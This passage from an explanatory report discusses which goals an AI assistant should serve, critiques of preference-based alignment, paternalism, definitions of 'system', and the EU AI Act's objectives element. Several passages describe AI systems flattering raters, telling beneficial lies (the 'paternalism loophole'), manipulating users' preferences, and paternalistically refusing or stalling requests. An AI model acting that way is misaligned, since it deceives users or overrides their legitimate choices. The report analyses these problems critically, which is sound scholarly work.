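posts, where the first term counts the worthwhile ones and the second counts those read on impulse. The session's net value to the deliberate side is

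(v − c)/(1 − q) − cp/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3 and c is 1. The platform can make its feed harder to put down, which raises p, or find more worthwhile posts, which raises q.

| Feed | Worthwhile posts | Posts read on impulse | Total posts | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Harder to put down (q = 0.8, p = 0.9) | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| More worthwhile posts (q = 0.9, p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |

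Both changes increase engagement, but the one that increases it more removes almost all of the feed's value. Even a platform that cared only about its users would choose the wrong feed if it judged by the number of posts read. If p rose to 0.92, the net value would be −1.5, and the deliberate side would be better off deleting the app. Engagement could therefore rise for months and then suddenly drop to zero, with no earlier sign of trouble in the platform's figures.

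Both sides of the user have wants, since the impulsive side pursues one outcome by scrolling and the deliberate side pursues another by deleting the app. In the model, only the deliberate side's preferences count as the user's benefit, which is an assumption. Someone might need rest while their deliberate side insists on working until midnight and their impulsive side scrolls. So neither people's habits nor their careful reflections directly measure what they need.

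### Which goal an AI assistant should serve

An AI assistant faces the same choice in a wider range of situations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things it could follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, their revealed preferences, their informed preferences, their interests, or values. Informed preferences are what the person would want if they were rational and well informed. Interests are what is good for the person, and values concern what the assistant morally ought to do.

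Suppose that at midnight a student tells an assistant to write an essay that is due at nine.

| The assistant follows | What it might do | Kind of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Write an essay on the set question | Assigned purpose |
| Intentions | Write one that will pass and sounds like the student | Assigned purpose |
| Revealed preferences | Leave out explanations, which the student always skips | Want |
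| Informed preferences | Help plan the essay, because the same topic will be in the exam | A want that the student would have |
| Interests | Help the student learn the material and get some sleep | Mostly need |
| Values | Refuse to help deceive the examiner | None of the three |

Instructions and intentions are ends that the student has for the assistant, so they are assigned purposes. They differ when someone asks for the wrong thing, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold and didn't mean his food. Revealed preferences are the student's own wants, inferred from past behaviour. Informed preferences are harder to classify, because nobody can observe what a better-informed student would choose, and the actual student may not want it.

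Interests are close to needs in Wiggins's absolute sense, where going without causes harm whatever the person chooses. But interests are broader, because a holiday can be in someone's interest even if they don't need one. Values are standards for deciding which needs, wants and purposes should prevail, and don't fit any of the three kinds. They can cover the interests of people other than the user, such as students who wrote their own essays.

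Gabriel finds a weakness in each option. An assistant that follows intentions will help someone who intends harm. Revealed preferences include addictions, and people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little. Even informed preferences may be unjust, and serving one person's interests can hurt someone else. Gabriel favors values, but people disagree about them, so the task is to find principles that people with different moral views could all accept as fair.

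People disagree about what they want from AI. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. People also meant different things by truthfulness, such as cited sources, expert opinion or a willingness to give unpopular views. Many distinguished what the AI should do by default from what it should do on request. These were short answers in a longer survey, so they probably show what came to mind first rather than settled convictions.

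### The case against relying on preferences

Companies usually train assistants partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

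In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this approach "preferentist". Smart and colleagues summarise it as assuming that preferences adequately represent values, that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that training AI on preference data is a sound way to make it safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject these assumptions. They argue that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects would negotiate. A tutor's role, for example, includes telling students when they are wrong.

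In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences mix values with impulses, social pressure and addiction. Someone who repeatedly puts work before friends may be ambitious or may be afraid of what their family will think, and a ranking of their choices would be the same either way. Information about what people value gets worse as it moves through an organisation. In their example, a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the feed, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors.

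An economist could reply by excluding choices people make when addicted or misinformed. Edelman and colleagues answer that somebody then has to decide what counts as addiction or full information, and that a ranking of preferences can't settle this. That seems right, but preferences could still be useful. They need interpretation, much as the dinner guest's refusal of the last apple did.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object instead that people's clear preferences can still be bad guides. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but when they rate answers they tend to reward agreement, so training on those ratings teaches models to flatter. Kazeev and Phan would train AI to be competent, within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever raters prefer. They would judge a business plan by whether the business survives, not by whether its owner liked the advice.

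The most awkward problem with preferences is that an AI system can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people's preferences are layered, from momentary urges to lasting values, and that they shift with age, hunger and circumstances. It also reviews evidence that people partly form their preferences by acting. For example, someone who makes a hard choice often comes to value the chosen option more. A system that decides what people see will therefore help shape the preferences it is trying to satisfy.

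Suppose a reader would rate gardening articles 6 out of 10 and angry political ones 4. After a system shows them angry articles for a month, they rate those 8. The system's service has improved from 6 to 8 by the reader's new tastes but fallen from 6 to 4 by their old ones, and the ratings can't show which tastes should count.

Always judging by people's old tastes would be a mistake, because we would then also have to condemn a music course that taught someone to love opera. A system that orders articles can't avoid influencing people, since any order affects what they read. Kanwal and Tran propose governing how preferences change, so that people endorse the changes on reflection, have accurate information and are protected from manipulation.

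Endorsement on its own is a weak test, because successful manipulation might produce it. A more informative test would be to explain to the reader how their tastes changed and why the system chose those articles, then see whether they still approve. A music student would rarely mind learning that the teacher had planned the course to make them enjoy opera, but the reader might well object to learning that anger kept them on the site. This test can also fail, because some people would approve of almost anything after enough exposure.

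### Paternalism

Anyone who claims to know what people need has a reason to overrule them, because a need holds whatever the person chooses. This is a problem with having AI serve people's needs directly, even if their wants are poor guides. For example, an assistant that stops responding at 11 p.m. because its user needs sleep would be a nuisance to a nurse who works night shifts.

Part of the problem is the lack of evidence about what individuals need. The studies of psychological needs mostly found what is associated with well-being on average, which is little help in determining what a particular person needs at a particular time. Even for vitamins and minerals, Alanazi and colleagues note that researchers lack methods for determining how much an individual requires. An assistant would usually know far less about its user's needs than a nutritionist knows about a patient's.

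Kazeev and Phan identify another danger, which they call the "paternalism loophole". A system rewarded in training for good outcomes will learn to tell lies that help produce them. It might exaggerate how well a treatment works because confident patients are more likely to take their medicine. Unlike flattery, which is meant to win approval, such a lie is meant to benefit the person deceived. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a rule the system must not break, whatever the outcome.

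Kazeev and Phan's rule prevents only some paternalism, because an assistant can be paternalistic without lying. It could truthfully tell the student that it won't discuss the essay until they have slept. Kazeev and Phan also let the user's own goal determine which outcome counts, which helps. But if the student's goal is only to pass, the assistant again serves a purpose that may conflict with what the student needs.

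People who emphasise preferences can point to a competent adult who refuses an operation because they would rather have a shorter life at home. Many who emphasise needs would agree that a doctor should respect this, and could add that autonomy is a psychological need, as Deci and Ryan hold. This reply is reasonable, but if autonomy always outweighs other needs, a theory based on needs leads to the same decisions as one based on considered preferences. If autonomy outweighs them only sometimes, somebody still has to decide when to overrule the patient.

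The strongest case for putting needs before preferences is that of a gambler who keeps betting money their family needs for rent. Defenders of preferences can reply that most such gamblers also want to stop, so an assistant that helps them stop is serving one of their wants. They can also argue that a person who lacks a vitamin but feels no hunger for it would want it if they knew, so the assistant should tell them. This reply is weaker for a gambler who doesn't want to stop even when fully informed. An assistant guided by preferences should then help with the bet, unless it also counts the family's preferences.

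In many everyday cases, an assistant can avoid choosing between the two sides by giving information. It can write what the user asks for and mention the exam, or say that a symptom sounds like a deficiency. The user learns about a possible need and can still ignore it. Information helps less with compulsive behaviour, because the gambler usually already knows about the rent.

It also matters who assigned the assistant its purpose. If a school provides an assistant to help students learn, and tells them so, its refusal to write essays isn't paternalistic, because students can use other programs for other things. The charge of paternalism is stronger against a general assistant that people rely on for most of their work, because its maker's view of what they need would affect all of that work.

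People can set limits for themselves. A gambler might tell their assistant on Sunday to block betting sites and on Friday to unblock them. Both instructions come from the same person, so a rule to follow instructions doesn't settle which one the assistant should follow. If the gambler agreed on Sunday to a 24-hour delay before any change, the assistant can accept Friday's instruction and carry it out on Saturday. The urge to gamble may have passed by then, and the assistant won't have had to decide what the gambler needs.

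## Whether defining a system requires naming its goals

Engineers have often defined a system as a set of parts that serves some purpose. If they are right, nobody can identify a system first and then find out what it needs, wants or is for. Astronomers and biologists usually talk about solar systems and nervous systems without first agreeing on a purpose for them.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating four questions as one. Suppose a clock has stopped. We can ask whether its parts form a system, where that system ends (for example, whether it includes the battery), what kind of system it is, and whether it is working well. Any answer to the last question has to mention telling the time, but answers to the other three may not need to.

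### What makes something a system

The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, an international standard for engineers, defined a system as a "combination of interacting elements organized to achieve one or more stated purposes". SEBoK's *System (glossary)*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, gives this alongside the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy's 1968 definition of a system as simply a set of elements in interaction. According to the glossary, Bertalanffy's definition applies to natural, social and technical systems, while the ISO definition suits only systems that people engineer.

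Not everyone follows this restriction. FHWA, the US highway agency, quotes the ISO wording and adds that it covers almost anything, even the solar system. The planets interact, but nobody has stated what they are for. Some people believe a creator arranged them for a purpose, but astronomers don't have to settle that question to know which bodies belong to the solar system or where Jupiter will be next year.

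Ackoff's 1971 definition avoids the problem because it requires only two or more elements, each connected to every other directly or indirectly. In *Re-Creating the Corporation* (1999), Ackoff came closer to the engineers by describing a system as a whole with one or more defining properties or functions. A car's function, for example, is to carry people, which none of its parts can do alone. But the planets can still count as a system under this definition, because a whole can qualify by its properties instead of a function.

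The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) used to define a system as an integrated set of elements that "accomplish a defined objective". In 2016 it asked a team of Fellows (senior members) to review the wording. The team's draft, *Recommended Definitions of “System” and “Systems Engineering”* (2018), objects that natural systems have no objective that anyone defined beforehand. The old wording also overlooked natural parts inside engineered systems and the unintended effects of interactions, and made it harder for engineers to learn from scientists who study other kinds of system.

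*Defining "System"* (Sillitto, Griego and colleagues, 2017) connects the change to the work that INCOSE expects engineers to do in future, such as managing natural resources and food production. Someone who designs flood defences has to understand the river as a system, whether or not the river has a purpose.

The team also surveyed Fellows and members of INCOSE's systems science group. Sillitto, Dori and colleagues (2018) report in *What do we mean by “system”?* that nearly 90% of respondents considered emergent properties, which the whole has but the separate parts lack, essential to a system, while only about 25% considered a defined purpose or goal essential. The answers fell into five views of what a system is, and later correspondence revealed two more. On one view systems are purely mental constructs, on another they exist only in the physical world, and on a third only complex things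 that sustain themselves are systems.

Most of the 26 Fellows who responded to the survey didn't treat purpose as part of the meaning of "system". The survey was small, and no survey can establish what a system is, but it is reasonable evidence about how engineers use the word.

*Systems Engineering and System Definitions* (Sillitto, Martin and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as "an arrangement of parts or elements that together exhibit behavior or meaning" that the parts do not have individually. "Behavior" covers physical systems, and "meaning" covers conceptual ones, such as a theory or a book. The paper includes purpose only in its definition of a narrower term, "engineered system", which is a system that people have "designed or adapted" to achieve one or more intended purposes in its expected environment.

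The definition of a system in ISO/IEC/IEEE's standard *Systems and software engineering* (2023) seems to have moved towards INCOSE's, replacing the stated purposes of the 2015 edition with a stated behaviour or meaning. The standard still covers only "systems created by humans", so the change makes little practical difference to its users. According to INCOSE's handbook (2023), the two bodies now also share a definition of systems engineering, which concerns engineered systems.

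### The case for putting purpose in the definition

The philosopher C. West Churchman, who supervised Ackoff's doctorate, defined a system in *The Systems Approach* (1968) as a set of parts coordinated to accomplish a set of goals. He thought that people describe things badly when they start with structure, as when they list a car's wheels and engine before saying what the car is for. In *The Design of Inquiring Systems* (1971), he went further and listed nine conditions that a system must meet. These include having a measure of performance, a client whose interests it serves, a decision-maker who can change how its parts perform, and a designer who intends to make it more valuable to the client.

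The solar system has no client, so it doesn't count as a system under Churchman's definition. Churchman could accept this, because the theory was for people who run or improve organisations, and they do need to ask about goals. In one of Churchman's examples, the staff of a medical laboratory think their objective is to produce accurate tests. Accuracy matters only because it helps doctors to diagnose patients, and staff who forget this may spend money on precision that no doctor can use. This is a good reason to ask what a laboratory is for before trying to improve it, but it doesn't show that a laboratory is a system only if someone has asked.

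Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, gave a less demanding version in *Thinking in Systems* (2008). A system must have elements, interconnections, and a function or purpose, and "function" is usually the word for nonhuman systems. Meadows counts a football team as a system, but not sand scattered on a road by chance. A team can replace all its players and remain much the same system, but changing its purpose from winning to losing would make it a very different one.

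The sand is a poor test of whether purpose is necessary, because it also lacks interconnections. A better test is something with strong interconnections and no apparent purpose, such as a swinging pendulum or the solar system. Meadows counts the solar system as a system, so it must have a function in her sense, perhaps keeping the planets in their orbits. But if any stable result counts as a function, requiring one adds almost nothing to INCOSE's requirement that the whole behave in some way. A stricter meaning of "function" might exclude the solar system.

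| Source | What turns parts into a system | Mentions a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bertalanffy (1968) | They interact | No |
| Churchman (1968) | Coordination to accomplish goals | Yes |
| Ackoff (1971) | Each connects to every other, directly or not | No |
| Meadows (2008) | Interconnections, and a function or purpose | Yes, in a weak sense |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE (2015) | Organisation to achieve stated purposes | Yes |
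| INCOSE (2019) | Together they show behaviour or meaning that they lack individually | No |

Meadows could also point out that anything physical that lasts has needs, so every physical system has goals in that sense. But those needs can't be used to identify the system, because nobody can work them out without first describing it. To calculate how much charge the fruit robot needs, for example, an engineer must already know how its battery, motors and charger affect one another.

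A more serious worry about definitions without goals is that they count too many things as systems. Two pebbles on a beach attract each other very weakly by gravity, so they are a system by Ackoff's 1971 definition. Requiring a purpose wouldn't exclude them, because someone could give them one by deciding to use both to hold down a picnic blanket. A better remedy is to require stronger connections. According to the 2019 INCOSE document, a physical system should show effects that its parts can't produce separately, and typically also have processes that hold it together. The fruit robot easily meets both criteria, while the pebbles barely meet either.

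*What Is a System?* (2026) makes interactions the basic units of a system, instead of starting with parts and adding behaviour later. Each interaction records who takes part and what happens, and a small grammar combines interactions in sequence, as alternatives or at the same time. For the fruit robot, "the camera sends an image to the controller" would come before either "the arm grasps a pear" or "the belt moves on", while "the gauge reports the charge" runs alongside. The description would be the same whether the packer wanted the robot to sort fruit or to entertain visitors, as we should expect if an assigned purpose belongs to the packer. But someone still has to decide which interactions to write down.

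### Where a system ends

Churchman decided what belongs to a system by asking whether you can do something about it and whether it matters to your objectives. If it matters but you can't change it, it belongs to the environment. For the fruit packer, the position of the charging station matters and the packer can move it, so it is part of the system. The mains voltage also matters, but the packer can't change it, so it is part of the environment. If the packer bought a generator, the electricity supply would become part of the system.

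On this test, the boundary depends on a goal and on someone's power to pursue it. Engineers disagree about whether that is true in general. In INCOSE's surveys, most respondents who thought of systems as mental constructs considered the boundary a free choice. Some who thought systems exist in the physical world believed that investigators can discover the boundary by objective criteria. The *system* entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, describes the boundary as an "imaginary surface" that cuts a system's links with everything else.

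An engineer can draw a system's boundary without mentioning goals by looking for places where the links between parts are weak. The economist Herbert Simon illustrated this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a building divided into rooms, and each room into cubicles by thin partitions. Heat passes quickly between cubicles and slowly between rooms. Suppose that after time t a temperature difference shrinks to e^(−t/τ) of its original size, where τ is 10 minutes between cubicles in the same room and 5 hours between rooms. After an hour, e^(−6), or about 0.2%, of the original difference remains between cubicles in the same room, and e^(−0.2), or about 82%, remains between rooms. On that timescale, the engineer can treat each room as one unit, but not the whole building.

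After 30 hours the difference between rooms has also fallen to about 0.2%, and the building behaves as one unit. The best boundary therefore depends on how long a period the engineer wants to study, which is a goal of the engineer, not of the building. The Electropedia entry similarly notes that people generally define a system with a given objective in view. An investigator's reason for studying something is easy to confuse with the thing's own purpose, and this confusion probably explains some of the support for including purpose in the definition.

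A few systems make their own boundaries. A cell builds the membrane that separates it from the surrounding water, whether or not anyone studies it. But a question about goals may still need a wider boundary than the one the system makes. To explain how a cow gets its energy from grass, one has to include the microbes in its gut, although they are separate organisms with their own membranes.

Assigning responsibility raises the same difficulty. The 2023 standard allows engineers to treat a skilled operator as part of a system or as someone outside it. If a crane driver drops a load by mistake, the system has failed if it includes the driver, but not if it is the crane alone. Both boundaries describe the parts equally accurately, but an accident investigator needs the wider one because the purpose in question, moving loads safely, also depends on the driver.

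### Kinds of natural system

Organisms are the most difficult natural case, because people find it hard to describe them without saying what their parts are for. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant tried to explain why. His example is a tree, which produces itself in three ways. It produces other trees of its kind, it grows by turning outside matter into its own substance, and its parts keep one another alive, as the leaves do when they feed the tree that grew them. In a watch, one part moves another but doesn't produce it, and the watch can't replace a missing wheel or make other watches.

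Kant called something a natural end if it is cause and effect of itself in this way. Its parts, like the watch's, are possible only through their relation to the whole, but they also produce one another, so we needn't look for a watchmaker. Kant thought that people can't understand such a thing through mechanical laws alone, and doubted that there would ever be a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass that way. He concluded that we have to judge organisms as if they had purposes. He meant this as a rule for investigating them, not as proof that nature has purposes. A botanist following the rule assumes that each part of a plant is good for something.

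Darwin later explained how useful organs could arise without a plan, which weakens Kant's claim about what people can understand. Kant's rule is still good advice, since biologists often discover what an organ does by asking what it is for. Advice about how to study a thing is not a definition of it, though. A detective may do well to assume that every object in a room is a clue, but the assumption doesn't change what is in the room.

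The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela tried to define living things without mentioning purpose. In work from the early 1970s, which appeared in English in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), they described a living system as a network of processes that produce components, which keep regenerating the network through their interactions and make it a distinct unit in physical space. They called this autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. A cell qualifies because its chemical reactions make the enzymes and membrane that allow those reactions to continue, whereas a car factory produces something other than itself.

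They also separated a system's organisation from its structure. The organisation is the set of relations that makes something a member of its class, while the structure is the particular parts and relations that realise it. In their later example, a toilet's water-level control needs one part that detects the level and another that can stop the flow. Replacing a plastic float with a wooden one would change the structure but not the organisation.

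Maturana and Varela concluded that living systems are purposeless. An observer may find it convenient to say that a bacterium swims in order to feed, but on their view the purpose is part of the observer's description rather than the bacterium's organisation. In this report's terms, they denied that purpose is needed to say what an organism is. They could still agree that a bacterium depends on sugar, and an observer could still test whether it pursues sugar.

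Varela later changed his mind. *Life after Kant*, a paper he wrote with Andreas Weber, published in 2002, a year after Varela's death, argues that organisms really do have purposes. An organism must keep producing itself or stop existing, so it has something at stake, and its surroundings become good or bad from its point of view. Sugar, for example, becomes food only when there is an organism, such as a bacterium, that can live on it. Weber and Varela draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that we can recognise this concern for continued life in other organisms because we are alive ourselves. They conclude that Kant's "as if" was too cautious.

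Corti's objection to the organisational account can also be made against the step from "will stop existing" to "has something at stake", since that account also derives an organism's ends from its self-maintenance. Jonas's appeal to our own experience doesn't justify the step, because people also see concern in cartoon shapes that chase one another. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who is sympathetic to Weber and Varela, raised a different problem in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). A system either produces itself or doesn't, so autopoiesis alone can't make one situation slightly better than another for a bacterium that survives in both. Di Paolo added adaptivity, the capacity to detect and correct a drift towards the limits of survival.

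Whichever view is right, the reversal has little effect on how to define an organism. Weber and Varela kept the definition of an organism as a self-producing network and drew a new conclusion from it. A biologist could use that definition to identify organisms and then debate whether they have purposes, a question on which Varela changed his mind.

The definition has awkward cases, such as a frozen embryo. It produces almost nothing, but most biologists would call it an organism, or at least something that can become one again. They can justify this by what the embryo would do once thawed, which requires a claim about its capacities but not about what it is for.

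"Heart" is harder to define than "organism", because structure alone isn't enough to define it. A fish's heart has two main chambers, a frog's has three and a human's has four, while an insect's is a long tube along its back. A definition broad enough to cover all of these, such as a hollow muscular organ, would also cover the bladder. Requiring the organ to pump blood (or the insect's equivalent) excludes the bladder, but it also excludes a human heart that has stopped.

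The philosopher Karen Neander argued that biologists classify organs by what they are supposed to do, so a heart that can't pump is still a heart because it is for pumping. Ron Amundson and George Lauder replied in *Function without Purpose* (1994) that anatomists usually classify organs by descent. Your heart and a frog's are both hearts because they come from the same organ in a shared ancestor. This definition includes a stopped heart without mentioning purpose, but it depends on history as well as structure.

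Descent doesn't account for every use of the word "heart". A mechanical heart has no biological ancestors, and octopuses and humans may have no common ancestor that had a heart. A cardiac surgeon who calls the machine a heart is classifying it by function, while an anatomist who traces how the frog's third chamber relates to our four is classifying by descent. Both classifications are useful, so whether "heart" needs a function depends on which one the speaker means.

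### Kinds of artificial system

Purpose seems to matter more for artefacts. The usual argument uses an example such as the stopped kitchen clock, which is still a clock even though it doesn't tell the time, so telling the time can't be what makes it one. But people made both working and stopped clocks to tell the time. On this argument, an artefact's purpose, rather than its performance, determines what kind of thing it is.

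The argument needs more than this, because a stopped clock also has the same structure as working ones, with hands, a dial and gears. But structure fails to define clocks, much as it fails to define hearts. A sundial has no gears, an hourglass has no hands, and a digital clock has neither. It is difficult to say why they all belong in one category without mentioning time. By contrast, a clock painted on a theatre backdrop has hands and a dial, but the painter made it only to look like a clock.

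Intention isn't enough, though. If someone who knows nothing about clocks glues some bottle tops together and hopes they will tell the time, they haven't made a clock, even a broken one. In *Realism and Human Kinds* (2003), the philosopher Amie Thomasson requires the maker's intention to have largely succeeded. The maker must have a reasonable idea of what such things are like and produce most of the features they had in mind. This requirement rules out the bottle tops but not a clock with a jammed gear. Structure therefore matters even for kinds that people define by purpose.

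Something can also be a clock without being a system. If someone drops the clock down a well and its parts scatter, we might still say that there is a clock at the bottom, in pieces. By INCOSE's definition, the pieces are no longer a system, because they do nothing together that they don't do separately. The 2018 draft calls such a collection a heap.

Cases of reuse show that the argument doesn't extend to everything in an artificial system. Suppose engineers dam a river and send its water through turbines. The river now has an assigned purpose, and the plant as a whole can be an engineered system by the 2019 INCOSE definition, since people have adapted it to generate power. If the company goes bankrupt and the turbines stop, people will call the plant disused, but not the river. Purpose helped to make the plant the kind of thing it is, but the river was already a river before it had an assigned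 purpose and remains one after losing it.

INCOSE's 2018 draft puts such mixtures in a class of hybrid systems and divides them by what people have done to them.

| Type | Example in the draft | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally occurring | An ant colony | Nothing |
| Influenced | Water flowing below a dam | Affected it from outside |
| Modified | A shipping canal | Changed its parts or their arrangement |
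| Artificial | An aeroplane | Created it |

These categories record a system's origin, so an investigator can apply them without knowing what anyone wanted. Slower water below a dam belongs in the same category whether the engineers meant to slow it to protect a town or never thought about it.

Reuse can still give a natural thing a new label. A sheltered bay becomes a harbour when ships start to use it, even if nobody has built a quay. "Bay" describes the shape of the coast, and "harbour" describes what people do there. Someone who asks what kind of system the bay is may therefore get two correct answers, and only "harbour" mentions a goal.

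Likewise, defining something that people make doesn't always require naming its purpose. Engineers define a spam filter by its purpose, which is to separate unwanted messages from the rest, but they define a neural network by its structure, as layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights. One program can be both. If its owner starts using it to sort customer complaints instead, it may stop being a spam filter, but it will still be a neural network.

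Some artificial systems have no purpose. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using programs to price the same book about flies. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out from the changing prices that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the second set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of changes therefore multiplied the prices by about 1.27. At that rate a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds, and the more expensive copy reached more than $23 million before somebody intervened.

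Each seller had a purpose for their own program, but nobody had one for the pair. The pair was still a system, since neither program would have raised its price like this without the other. The 2018 draft calls these unintended systems, which arise when people accidentally connect systems built for other reasons. They can do a lot of damage, and anyone who insisted on a purpose before looking for a system would probably miss them.

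### Whether a system is working well

It is much harder to judge whether a system works well or badly without referring to its goals. The Sun will eventually swell and may swallow the Earth. This would be bad for anything still living here, but it wouldn't mean that the solar system had malfunctioned. The same flood is a failure if the river is part of a town's flood defences, but may be a benefit if the river is part of a wetland that birds depend on.

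A definition of a system is flawed if it covers only systems that work. In dependability, the study of how reliably things work, Electropedia's *system* (2015) required a set of items that "collectively fulfill a requirement". Taken literally, this definition means that a water pump stops being a system when it breaks, which is when a reliability engineer wants to study it. Electropedia's *system* (2024) instead requires interacting parts that collectively have one or more purposes. A broken pump can still have a purpose, so it can still count as a system under the new definition.

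It also makes sense that this definition includes purpose, although the same vocabulary's general entry mentions it only in a note. A pump that delivers 90 litres a minute has failed if the farmer needs 100, but is working well if the farmer needs 80. An engineer can't calculate how often the pump fails without knowing how much water the farmer needs.

INCOSE made a similar correction. Its 2018 draft said that people design an engineered system to achieve a purpose and "deliver value to beneficiaries", while doing minimal harm. On one reading, a bridge whose designers cared little about harm wouldn't count as an engineered system, even a bad one. The 2019 definition doesn't mention value or harm and requires only intended purposes and compliance with constraints. The document also mentions badly engineered systems, so the definition is clearly meant to include them.

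The goal in such a judgement doesn't have to be an assigned purpose. It can be a need, as when a doctor says that a patient's kidneys are working badly because the patient will die without treatment. It can also be a want, as an observer might say that a bacterium is swimming badly because it keeps missing the sugar it pursues. The 2019 document gives a standard based on need for what it calls viable systems, which can sustain and repair themselves and adapt to change within certain limits. By this standard, a forest that no longer recovers from fires does worse than one that still recovers, even if its owner planted it for firewood and is very pleased with the result.

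An assessment can mislead readers if it uses one standard but seems to use another. A report that a fishery is "healthy" may mean that the fish can keep up their numbers, or that the boats are making money. A fleet can make excellent profits for years while catching fish faster than they breed. A report on the fishery's health therefore needs to state which goal it is using, while a report on where the fishery is or what lives in it does not.

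### Objectives in the EU's definition of an AI system

The EU's AI Act includes goals in its definition of an AI system. Article 3(1) defines one as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The European Commission's guidelines list objectives as the fourth of seven elements in this definition. The word "may" makes adaptation optional, but the definition doesn't qualify objectives in this way, so a system apparently needs at least one.

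One way to test whether requiring an objective narrows the definition is to look at the cases the guidelines exclude. It is easy to name an objective for each of them.

| System outside the definition | An objective it could have | The guidelines' reason |
|---|---|---|
| A database search for last month's buyers of a product | Finding every such buyer | It follows fixed instructions that people wrote |
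| A traditional chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by hand-written rules | Reaching high-scoring positions | It applies predefined rules and doesn't learn from data |
| Linear regression used to speed up an established calculation | Making the prediction error small | It doesn't go beyond basic data processing |
| A forecast that repeats last week's average temperature | Predicting tomorrow's temperature | A basic statistical rule can perform as well |

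The chess program has a more explicit objective than many systems the Act covers, since a programmer wrote down the score its moves are meant to raise. The guidelines exclude it because it doesn't learn. Elsewhere they list searching and logical reasoning from encoded knowledge among the techniques that can make something an AI system, so the chess program is arguably a borderline case. But whether it qualifies depends on how it arrives at its outputs, not on its objective. The guidelines also exclude systems that people operate entirely by hand, because those systems lack autonomy.

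The objectives element seems to exclude almost nothing by itself. Observers may deduce implicit objectives from behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some goal will fit any behaviour if the observer may assume anything about how well the system plans. Even a program that prints random words could have the implicit objective of being unpredictable. A company would probably not escape the Act by arguing that its product had no objective.

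The Commission's original 2021 proposal referred to "a given set of human-defined objectives", which might have excluded more systems. A company might have argued that its system fell outside the law because nobody had defined the goal it picked up in training. Such systems are among those a regulator would most want to cover. The words "explicit or implicit" remove this argument, but they do so by making the condition very easy to meet.

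The element may be better understood as part of the inference condition. To infer how to generate outputs, a system or its training process needs some way to count one output as better than another. The Act's explanatory text describes machine learning as learning from data "how to achieve certain objectives". A spam filter can learn from labelled messages only because its training scores it on how many it labels correctly. On this reading, anything that meets the inference condition already has an objective, and mentioning objectives separately makes this explicit without narrowing the category.

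The guidelines also allow an element to be present in only one phase of a system's life. Developers may score a filter only while they are building it, and the finished program may contain no trace of the scoring formula. The program can still be an AI system when a customer installs it. Regulators can therefore decide that the Act applies to a system without first working out what, if anything, the finished system pursues.
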